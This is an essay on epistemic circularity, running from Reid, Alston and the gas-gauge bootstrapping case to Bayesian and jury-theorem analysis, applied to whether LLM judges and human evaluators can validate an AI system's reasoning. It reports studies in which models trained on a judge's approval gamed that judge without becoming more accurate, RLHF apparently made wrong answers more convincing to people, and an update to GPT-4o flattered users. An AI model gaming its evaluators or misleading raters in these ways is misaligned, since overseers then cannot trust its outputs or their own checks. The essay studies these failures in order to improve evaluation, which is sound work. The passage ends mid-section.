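# Can evaluators validate an AI system's reasoning when they share its faculties?

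## What does it mean for an evaluator to share a system's faculties?

In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid asked how anyone could prove that human reason is trustworthy, since anyone judging the proof would have to use reason. Reid compared this to trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this procedure is useless because the man would say yes whether he was honest or not.

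Reid's problem has a practical counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI). Before people rely on an AI system's arguments, an evaluator, which may be a person, a model or a panel, has to judge whether the system reasons well. The system being judged is the system under test. The evaluator can then offer a certification, which is a reasoned statement that the system's reasoning is reliable for a stated kind of task. But the evaluator may be prone to the same mistakes it should catch, or the system may have affected the evaluator's judgement. Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?* quotes the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, who calls for "validating validators" and compares self-evaluating AI to a microphone held close to a speaker, where the loop amplifies any noise.

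Reid's man is an extreme case, though, because his reply is the same whatever the truth is. Most evaluators overlap with the system only in part. Two pupils of the same bad physics teacher may share a wrong idea about falling bodies but still catch each other's arithmetic mistakes. A certificate from a partly dependent evaluator could therefore be worthless, weak but informative, or even sound, depending on what the evaluator and the system have in common and how they came to have it.

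### Models, traces and judges

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar and facts from this text, which also contains fallacies and popular misconceptions.

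OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of ChatGPT's training. The company fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. When the ratings come from people, or from a second model that imitates people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training directly increases the raters' approval, and it increases correctness only as far as the raters can recognise it.

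Many models write out steps before the answer or along with it. These steps are the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and an evaluator can read them much as a teacher reads a pupil's working. (Whether the trace reports what in fact produced the answer is a separate matter.)

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators use LLM judges, which are large language models that grade a model's output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says these judges make large-scale testing and continuous monitoring cheap. But they pass bad output and fail good output often enough to matter, and their verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. Most pipelines still treat the verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual advice to choose a judge that is more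 capable than the model under evaluation and is neither that model nor a member of its family.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) holds that no such precaution can work. It argues that one language model's judgement of another's output is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated evaluator can remove the circularity. This is epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. The paper bases its conclusion on documented biases of LLM judges, such as a preference for long answers. Biases like these can be measured and partly corrected, so they are not enough to show that the circularity "cannot be eliminated".

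### Common origin, influence and selection

An evaluator can come to depend on the system in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar way for an evaluator to share a system's faculties is through a common origin. The two may have learned from the same data or by the same methods, or they may belong to the same model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a judge built on a GPT model may give high marks to medical text by another GPT model because neither can recognise the errors in it. A shared error is a mistake that the system makes and the evaluator misses because both are disposed to it.

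Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how shared errors distort a score. They had one model judge others by using its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. Whenever a model made the same mistake as the judge, the mistake counted as a correct answer. The judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one would hope, because the more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Human graders may also share an origin with the models whose arguments they grade, because people wrote so much of the training text.

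A system's output or assistance can influence an evaluator's judgement while the evaluator is forming it, even if the two have no common ancestry. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model judge answers to grade-school mathematics problems without an answer key. When told to work out each problem afresh and compare, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers it saw. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, it accepted about 1%.

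Most of the 72% acceptance rate for wrong answers came from the judge seeing the answer, not from a shared weakness. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. Human evaluators can be influenced in the same way if they read a fluent explanation before thinking the problem through, or check a system's work with that system's help.

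With selection, the system changes until the evaluator approves, while the evaluator can stay the same. Zhou also tested this by having a model write answers, grade them itself, and then learn to favour the kind it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. The share of all answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy, measured with a hidden answer key not used in the training, stayed at about 20%. Much of this gap between approval and accuracy came from the set-up, since Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason step by step, the gap fell from about 74 percentage points to around 10. Still, training on the judge's approval fairly clearly caused the gap to grow. When Zhou rewarded agreement with an answer key instead, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by three points.

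Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Before the full release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, but this trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether they liked the model, which is close to what the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well, and began to withdraw it within days.

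The experimental evidence on human raters is shakier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people working under a time limit. On questions about long passages, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passages, and that the model being trained was usually given too little of them to work out the answer. In the one setting they re-ran, with the full passages and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that optimising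 for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

Selection can occur even when nobody trains against an evaluator on purpose. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on search systems, warns that a system can absorb an evaluator's methods through its training data or shared rules of thumb, even when the two teams work separately. Common origin can also lead to selection. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers removed a section from high-quality papers and had a model write a replacement. Standard LLM judges scored the versions by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 above the human originals, but scoring guides that the researchers had tuned on good human writing reversed the ranking. If the originals were better, as the researchers reasonably assume for papers of this quality, training on the standard judges' scores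 would produce more of the prose that those judges overrate.

Influence and selection are together called shaping, because in both the system agrees with the evaluator as a result of contact between them. Agreement that comes from a common origin requires no contact.

An evaluator can be independent of an AI company and still share the faculties of the company's model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. That argument concerns independence from the company. An outside auditor who grades a model's arguments with a closely related model has that independence but may still share the model's blind spots. An in-house team that runs a proof through a mechanical checker avoids those blind spots but is not independent of the company.

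### What a certificate covers

A right answer can rest on bad reasoning. The argument "Mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; therefore whales are mammals" has a true conclusion, but the same form of argument would also classify crows as mammals. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that evaluators who test only outputs can mistake skill with language for skill at knowing things. It adds that even a correct response can do harm if it trains people to accept fluent text in place of warranted belief. In the experiments above, Kim and colleagues and Zhou checked final answers against a key, so a system that reached the right answer through bad reasoning would have passed. Reasoning matters for certification because sound reasoning is much of the reason to expect right answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

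Certificates also differ in scope. To certify one argument, the evaluator can check a single text step by step, and a mistake affects only that verdict. Certifying a system for a class of tasks is a much larger claim, because it covers arguments that the system has not yet written. It requires a fair sample of those tasks and a stated failure rate; good verdicts on easy problems would not support it for hard ones. In practice, such a certificate usually rests on many evaluators' verdicts about single arguments, and their errors carry over to it, so someone also has to certify the evaluators.

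One common way to check an evaluator is to measure its agreement with other evaluators. Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, an LLM judge that learned from AI-generated data, agreed with human judgements 88.7% of the time on a test set, according to a software executive whom Brodsky quotes. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the human judgements were right. A good score on one system also doesn't carry over to the next, because a judge's errors overlap with those of some models more than others. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

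Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the difficulty mathematically. P(s) is what an evaluator perceives of an input s, and the evaluator's verdict is a function of that perception, g(P(s)). If two inputs look the same to the evaluator, so that P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)), and the evaluator must give both the same verdict. If one is a sound argument and the other a subtly flawed copy, the evaluator approves both or rejects both. Establishing where its perception is too coarse requires a sharper evaluator, whose own limits raise the same question. An approval also doesn't show whether the evaluator could see the relevant differences.

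The theory covers only what an evaluator can tell apart. An evaluator needs this ability to judge well, but it does not guarantee good judgment. Under the theory, several evaluators who miss different distinctions can together tell more apart than the best of them can alone.

### A thousand arguments

In a simple example, a system writes 1,000 arguments on tasks of one kind. 800 are sound and 200 are flawed, meaning that the reasoning does not support the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. An evaluator reads each argument and approves or rejects it, without knowing how many are flawed or which ones. It can make two kinds of error: rejecting a sound argument or approving a flawed one. Its miss rate is the share of flawed arguments that it approves.

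Certifying one argument commits the evaluator to a single approval. Certifying the system means making a claim about many future arguments of the same kind, and certifying the evaluator requires estimating how often it misses this system's flaws.

Each route to dependence affects the 200 differently. With a common origin, the evaluator misses some flaws that it would have committed itself, while catching others. Under influence, it could have found a flaw by working alone, but following the argument leads it to miss the flaw. After selection, training has already removed many of the flaws that this evaluator would have rejected, so the 200 contain a larger share of flaws it approves than an ordinary batch of mistakes would.

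## Is testing a faculty by means of itself always circular?

Philosophers have mostly studied Reid's problem as it applies to ordinary human faculties such as sight and memory. William Alston, who gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary, asks in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) what reasons anyone could have for thinking that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it.

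The simplest reason to think perception is reliable would be a good track record. We could take a large, well-chosen sample of beliefs that people formed by looking or listening, and count how many are true. Each premise of the argument would have the form "At time t, person S formed the perceptual belief that p, and p is true." If 97% of the sampled beliefs are true, perception looks reliable.

Counting how often perception is right requires using perception. Suppose someone looks out the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person can go and look, but that uses perception again. A camera could record the scene, but someone has to look at the photographs. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could infer the goldfinch's presence, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's before they saw it. The laws and data of that science would still come from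 observation. Arguments from practical success have the same problem, because people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true.

Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability takes premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

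An argument is logically circular when its conclusion appears among its premises, as in "p, therefore p". The track-record argument isn't circular in this way, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of perception. But anyone who uses those premises assumes in practice that perception is reliable, and would have to appeal to its reliability if a critic kept asking how they knew the premises were true. Alston attributes this to the human situation, since creatures with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could give the same argument without circularity.

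More surprisingly, he thinks the argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person has justification for believing that there is a tree in front of her whenever there appears to be one and nothing counts against it. Then she needs no prior opinion about perception in general. Her premises are justified and the induction is legitimate, so she gains justification for the conclusion. The argument can reassure someone who relies on her senses every day but wonders whether she has any reason to, though it cannot persuade someone who rejects perception, since that person also rejects the premises.

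Suppose a person demanded an explicit argument for every belief, then for every premise of that argument, and so on. She would soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise in arguing for that same reliability, which is logical circularity. Alston concludes that nobody can complete this project for any belief, but he does not think scepticism follows, because people can have justified beliefs without having argued for all of them.

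By 1993 he was less comfortable. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that if perception is reliable, its track record can show that it is, but the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and this conditional result gives them "a stone instead of bread".

One way to reconcile the two positions is to say that the argument can justify but cannot persuade. In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that persuading someone rationally means giving her reasons she could recognise as reasons by her own principles, and a doubter can find no such reasons in a circular argument. The crystal ball example suggests a deeper fault, though. A sincere gazer with no critics to persuade would get the same favourable result, and it is hard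 to see what she would have learned.

### Roxanne and her gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel published a case in 2000 that removes the doubting audience altogether. His target was reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified just in case a reliable process produced it. Roxanne drives a car whose gas gauge works perfectly, but she has no evidence about whether it works. She never uses a dipstick or any other check. She reasons as follows:

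1. She looks at the gauge and believes that it reads "full".
2. Trusting the gauge, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She combines the two beliefs and infers that the reading is correct on this occasion.
4. She does the same on many other days, with various readings, and reaches the same verdict each time.
5. She concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Every step appears justified under reliabilism. Roxanne's first belief is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her second because the gauge is reliable. The rest is deduction and ordinary induction. She is therefore justified in believing that the gauge works, although she has never compared it with the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it to refute reliabilism.

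The fault may not lie in the induction, since Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* gives a variant without any. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she needs only one reading to infer that it is right today, and therefore that it is always right.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends the inductive step in the original case with arithmetic. A gauge that picks at random among five readings has a one in five chance of being right on a given day, and about a one in ten million chance of being right ten days running. So if Roxanne really were justified in believing that the gauge had made no mistakes in ten days, she could hardly remain undecided about its reliability. Barnett concludes that she goes wrong much earlier, when she trusts an untested gauge about the tank.

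### Knowing first that a source is reliable

Stewart Cohen proposed a principle in 2002 that would stop Roxanne at that early step. According to *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, the principle is that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Many epistemologists reject this, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Goldman, Nozick and Pryor among them. Cohen objects that rejecting the principle makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get, as it is for Roxanne.

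As worded, the principle leaves a loophole because it doesn't require knowledge of reliability to come first. Coherentists hold that beliefs become justified together, by fitting with one another. A coherentist could therefore say that Roxanne comes to know the fuel level and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, by the same reasoning as above. Both pieces of knowledge would still be just as easy to get. The principle therefore has to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it.

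The strengthened principle leads to the problem of the criterion, which the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics raised. The problem arises from two claims. The first is that nobody can know that a belief from a source is true without first knowing that the source is reliable. The second is that nobody can know that a source is reliable without first knowing that some beliefs from it are true. If both claims hold, nobody can know that a source is reliable or that any belief from it is true.

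Using a dipstick would not let Roxanne escape, because the same demand applies to the dipstick and to the eyesight with which she reads it. People have a limited number of sources, so the checking eventually comes back to one they have already used. This circle is worse than Alston's because each piece of knowledge requires another first, whereas his allows some beliefs to be justified before anyone has certified their source.

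Reid answered that the reliability of human faculties is a first principle, which people know directly through common sense without inferring it from anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that common sense is itself a faculty, so the strengthened principle requires people to know first that common sense is reliable. If Reid drops that requirement, people may accept that common sense is reliable on the basis of common sense alone. That is even easier than what Roxanne does, and it is close to believing a guru because he says he is reliable.

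Cohen's principle is too weak in another way. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which Charles owns a barometer that he knows to be either 95% reliable or perfectly reliable, with equal probability. He already knows that it is reliable, so Cohen's principle allows him to trust it. His confidence in any one reading should be 97.5%, halfway between the two possibilities. But he repeats Roxanne's mistake on a smaller scale by treating each reading as certain, counting a hundred successes in a hundred days, and concluding that the barometer is perfect.

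Barnett's remedy is to match trust to expected reliability, the average of a source's possible reliabilities weighted by probability. If nothing makes one answer from the source more credible than the opposite answer, a person's confidence in its report should equal that average. Charles then never credits the barometer with more successes than he had reason to expect, so its readings alone give him no reason to raise his estimate of its reliability.

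### What is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning?

Peter Markie and James Pryor have suggested that the only fault of a circular argument may be that it is useless for convincing people who doubt its conclusion. That fits a dispute with a sceptic but not Roxanne's case, because nobody in her story doubts the gauge and she isn't trying to convince anyone. She merely lacks information about the gauge, and bootstrapping seems a bad way to get any.

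Michael Bergmann holds that a circle is malignant if the person seriously doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise, as Bondy (2011) explains in *Against epistemic circularity*. Serious doubt includes withholding judgement. Bergmann's example is a juror who distrusts a witness called Hank, but declares herself satisfied when another juror reports hearing Hank say that he is trustworthy. Her doubt had already removed her reason to believe anything Hank says, so his statement cannot give her a reason to trust him. Bergmann also argues that some circles must be benign, because anyone who rejects scepticism and accepts that some beliefs are justified without inference has to allow them.

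How this applies to Roxanne depends on what "ought to" means. She has no doubts, so the circle looks benign and Bergmann's account seems to miss her mistake. A defender could say that someone with no evidence about a gauge should withhold judgement, which would make the circle malignant. But the defender must then explain why a person with no independent evidence about her own eyesight shouldn't withhold judgement about that too. Without an explanation, calling a circle "benign" means little more than that philosophers want to keep it.

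Bondy thinks the distinction makes no difference, and an example he uses against Alston suggests why. Someone with a heavy cold sniffs the milk and notices nothing sour. She has learned nothing about the milk, whether or not she was worried about it beforehand, because it would have smelled the same to her if it had gone off.

In a later paper, *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, Bondy turns this into an argument that reliabilists can use. Crystal balls and tea leaves can produce flawless records too, if nobody checks them by other means. Certifying sources from their own unchecked output would therefore approve many bad ones, so a reliabilist should count it as an unreliable process. Reliabilism then need not approve Roxanne's conclusion. The argument depends on describing the process broadly, because the narrower process of certifying this gauge from its own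 output gives a true conclusion every time.

#### Would she believe it anyway?

The milk example introduces a condition on knowledge called sensitivity, which Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended. Under this condition, a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Roxanne does not meet the condition, because if the gauge were faulty, she would still take each reading as correct and conclude that the gauge was reliable.

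The sensitivity condition gets her case right, but it has two problems. Her belief that the tank is full is sensitive, because the gauge works and would have read differently had the tank been half empty. Her belief that the gauge reads "full" is sensitive too, but her belief that the reading matches the tank is not, since she would hold it even if they didn't match. She would therefore know two things and fail to know an obvious consequence of them, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The condition also rules out some ordinary knowledge. Someone who left ice cubes in the hot sun hours ago can know without looking that the ice has melted, but would still believe this if it somehow hadn't.

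According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman asked in 1999 what unreliable vision would be like. If it were randomly unreliable, a person would see a chair, then a horse, then an empty floor, all in the same place within a minute. Her beliefs would contradict one another on a massive scale, and she would stop trusting her eyes. Her belief that vision is reliable therefore does pass the sensitivity test for random unreliability, even though she would detect the fault by using vision.

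Systematic unreliability, by contrast, could go unnoticed. If vision made every object, rulers included, look a tenth longer than it is, all her measurements would still agree and she would go on trusting her eyes. Whether the belief counts as sensitive therefore depends on which kind of unreliability is the more realistic alternative, and the encyclopedia suggests it may be the systematic kind.

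A gas gauge can have either kind of fault. Bondy points out that ordinary drivers check their gauges without thinking about it, because the needle sinks as they drive and rises when they fill up. Drivers would soon notice a gauge that jumped about at random. But if a gauge always read a quarter of a tank too high, its needle would still sink and rise as it should, and a driver without a dipstick might find out only when the car stopped with the needle at a quarter.

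#### Could the investigation have gone against her?

Titelbaum offers a diagnosis that doesn't require comparing possible worlds. He asks what Roxanne can foresee before she starts. Let p be the claim under investigation. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if three conditions hold:

- At the start, the person has no justification for p.
- She knows at the start that the investigation will not leave her with justification for denying p.
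- She also knows at the start that if p is true, the investigation will leave her with justification for p.

He illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, telling true ones if he has had any and inventing convincing ones if he hasn't. Giacomo talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. It would be absurd to say that the king now has justification for believing the rumour, since he arranged to hear the same sort of evidence either way.

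Roxanne is in the king's position if she understands her method. In Titelbaum's version, her brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day, so that no pattern in the readings could reveal a fault. She then knows beforehand that she will call every reading correct. If bootstrapping could justify her conclusion, she could gain a justified belief without risking evidence against it.

The requirement that a test be able to fail is much older than this debate. Titelbaum connects it with Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable only if observation could refute it, and traces it back to Francis Bacon. (It also has a probabilistic form, which compares the chance of a favourable result when the claim is true with the chance when it is false.)

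Vogel had anticipated an objection of this kind and answered it with a counterexample. The process by which people come to believe that they are conscious could never lead them to believe that they aren't, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that this process doesn't meet his first condition, because anyone able to investigate anything always has justification for believing that she is conscious. He allows exceptions, such as people who expect to lose part of their memory, and he doesn't claim to have found the only thing wrong with bootstrapping.

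His condition still seems the most useful of these diagnoses. It explains what is wrong with Roxanne's method even though nobody doubts the gauge, and a person can apply it before trusting a result. Philosophers can make a theory of knowledge satisfy it in several ways. They can deny that anyone has justification for anything, or deny that justification always carries over to the consequences of justified beliefs. They can also hold that a person who lacks justification can always tell that she lacks it. If the gauge was giving her no justification, Roxanne could then notice this and infer that it was broken, so her investigation could count against the gauge. Or they can hold, as Crispin Wright proposed, that people have some justification from the outset without earning it.

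### Asking a source about itself

Roxanne reads the gauge only to learn the fuel level. Barnett distinguishes her bootstrapping from self-verification, in which someone asks a source directly whether it is reliable. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. Raymond clearly accepts the answer too quickly. But unlike Roxanne's procedure, his could have produced an unfavorable answer, because a fool might have said no.

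The answer can therefore carry a little information. Suppose the island has only knights and fools, in equal numbers. If a hundred islanders are asked "Are you a knight?", all fifty knights say yes, and so do about twenty-five of the fifty fools. The probability that someone who says yes is a knight is two in three, up from one in two before the answer.

If the same islander had said that a neighbour was a knight, the probability that the neighbour was one would have been higher, at three in four. A fool who is wrong about himself has always claimed to be a knight, but when he is wrong about others he sometimes calls a knight a fool, so a smaller share of those mistakes are false claims that someone is a knight.

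This gives some support to Keith DeRose's 1992 reply to Reid, who compared such testing to asking a man whether he is honest. DeRose argues that using a faculty can reveal that it is unreliable, so finding that it passes its own test has some value.

Barnett thinks the reply fails against Descartes's worry that an evil demon might have designed human reason to go wrong. If the island again has knaves, they too will claim to be knights, since that is the wrong answer. With equal numbers of knights, knaves and fools, an islander's yes raises the probability that he is a knight from one third to two fifths, but it raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. His expected reliability stays at one half, so his next statement deserves no more trust than before. Self-verification can therefore be evidence against random error, but not against systematic error in the source's own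 favour.

### Unearned trust

Wright (2003) accepts most of the sceptic's case against circular arguments. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, he points out that an argument can be valid and have warranted (roughly, justified) premises and still be useless for learning its conclusion. A person can learn something from an argument only if her warrant for the premises does not depend on prior warrant for the conclusion. On this view the track-record argument fails, because nobody has warrant for beliefs about goldfinches without already having warrant for trusting perception.

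That seems to lead back to the problem of the criterion. To avoid it, Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, proposes that people have an "entitlement" to take certain things for granted, including the general reliability of perception. Entitlement is a kind of warrant that requires no evidence and doesn't have to be earned. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's notebooks, and Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, opens with the passage "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." To inquire into anything, people have to leave some things unquestioned during the inquiry.

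Entitlement does not cover gas gauges, so Wright, as Titelbaum explains, would require Roxanne to have evidence that her gauge works before she could learn anything about the tank from it. She needs no such evidence for her eyesight. Because she has warrant for trusting her eyesight from the start, no investigation of it can meet the first condition for being no-lose.

Wright's proposal faces several objections. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* raises the question of how secure knowledge could rest on less secure foundations. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the concern that the theory makes it too easy to turn a mere entitlement into full justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once the entitlement is in place, nothing in Wright's account seems to prevent someone from using perception to build up a favourable record for perception, in the way Alston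 describes. Another objection is that Wright has shown only that trusting one's senses is practical. A sceptic can agree that people have to use the faculties they have and still deny that this makes the results likely to be true.

Barnett sketches another way out, which lets people trust their own faculties without prior evidence but requires evidence before they trust anything external, such as a gauge or another person's word. If the only thing wrong with Roxanne is that she trusts an untested external source, people who use their own reasoning to examine their reasoning don't repeat her mistake. Much then depends on whether there is a good reason to treat faculties and external sources so differently, and Reid thought there was not.

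### Circles that can expose an error

None of these proposals certifies human reason from outside. Wright and Reid have people trust it without a test, Alston lets people use it to support its own reliability, and the strengthened form of Cohen's principle may imply that nobody knows anything. Mathematicians meet a related limit when they use a formal system to prove its own soundness. If circularity alone made a certificate worthless, every certificate humans have ever issued would be worthless too. The circularity objection that *Semantic Laundering* raises against LLM judges therefore cannot settle by itself whether they can validate an AI system's reasoning.

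It is more useful to ask whether a circular procedure can expose an error, and many can. When a second person looks for Alston's goldfinch, the check is still circular, as he says, because she too relies on sight. But she may see a sparrow, which would contradict the first observation. Roxanne can never find her gauge wrong this way, because she uses each reading to decide how full the tank is.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes a similar point about witnesses. Believing a witness because he says he is reliable is dogmatic, but a listener can legitimately judge his reliability from a rich body of his testimony if the listener does so critically. A witness who describes a whole day in detail has many chances to contradict himself, which he would not have if he merely said "I am honest."

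Even so, a well-prepared liar can tell a consistent story. As Goldman's contrast shows, a consistency check catches faults that vary from one occasion to the next but misses those that stay the same. An evaluator that shares a system's faculties has the same limitation. Of the 200 flawed arguments in the earlier example, it can reject those whose flaws conflict with something else it believes, but it can't detect the rest on its own.

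## How much is an approval worth when errors are shared?

An approval is evidence for an argument only if the evaluator approves sound arguments more often than flawed ones. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a degree of belief, gives the exact amount. In terms of odds it reads:

P(sound | approve) / P(flawed | approve) = P(sound) / P(flawed) × P(approve | sound) / P(approve | flawed)

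An approval multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by the likelihood ratio P(approve | sound) / P(approve | flawed), where the vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the miss rate. A ratio of 1, as in Roxanne's no-lose check of her gas gauge, leaves the odds unchanged.

In the batch of 1,000 arguments, 800 are sound and 200 flawed, so the odds start at four to one. Suppose the evaluator approves 95% of the sound arguments, or 760 of them. The value of its approval then depends on the miss rate alone:

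| Miss rate | Flawed arguments approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 9.5 | 97.4% |
| 70% | 140 | 1.36 | 84.4% |
| 95% | 190 | 1 | 80% |

When the evaluator in the bottom row approves an argument, the chance that the argument is sound is 80%, the same as before the check. People would be unlikely to notice this problem from the evaluator's overall score, since it judges 770 of the 1,000 arguments correctly.

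The middle evaluator's rejections are useful, but its approvals add little evidence. It rejects 40 sound arguments and 60 flawed ones, so a rejection raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 60%, while an approval raises the chance of soundness only from 80% to about 84%.

Training the system on the evaluator's approval can move the evaluator from the top row towards the bottom row, and the approvals will look the same as before.

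### A second opinion

A second reviewer also approves 95% of sound arguments and misses 10% of flawed ones. If its verdicts on sound arguments are independent of the first reviewer's, both approve the same 722 of the 800.

If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated too, both approve only 2 of the 200 flawed arguments, and an argument with two approvals is about 99.7% likely to be sound. This assumes conditional independence, which means that among sound arguments, and likewise among flawed ones, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The likelihood ratios of their approvals can then be multiplied, 9.5 × 9.5.

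If the second reviewer misses every flaw the first missed, it approves all 20 remaining flawed arguments, and about 97.3% of the arguments approved twice are sound. The second approval slightly lowers the probability that an argument is sound, because the second reviewer approves every flawed argument that reaches it but only 95% of the sound ones.

In the intermediate case, where a second reviewer catches half of the first one's misses, 98.6% of the arguments both approve are sound. The result depends on how the second reviewer does on the 20 flawed arguments the first one missed, and its record on the other 180 doesn't show that. Anyone who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent when the misses were fully shared would expect about 3 flawed arguments in every 1,000 that both approved, but would get about 27.

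### Voting panels

The case for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies when voters choose independently between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

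Condorcet's assumption that jurors vote independently requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes, as Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror has seen. A larger jury then gets better at reading that evidence, but its accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which may be well short of certainty. A panel of evaluators who all read the same polished argument is in much the same position.

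Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, that voters judge independently and that each is right more often than not. Holding fixed everything that influences the voters in common, such as the evidence and the difficulty of the question, can restore independence. But under some of those fixed conditions most voters will be wrong, so the second premise fails there.

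A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Let φ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are uncorrelated. If k evaluators have errors with the same variance v, and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of the panel's average error is (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). An average over n independent evaluators has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

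n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.1, nine evaluators are worth five independent ones, and a hundred are worth about nine. Adding more evaluators never raises the total above 1/φ, which is ten in this case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to LLM judges and finds an average φ of 0.39 on one dataset, which gives a limit of about 2.6 independent judges.

The formula is a simplification that treats all pairs alike. It describes the spread of an average rather than the chance that a majority is right. Its φ also usually mixes wrongful rejections with misses, although a certificate's value depends mostly on misses. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of a shared error varies from one input to the next, and they built their own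 theory around that variation.

### Why separately built checkers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee wrote about N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke would make unrelated mistakes.

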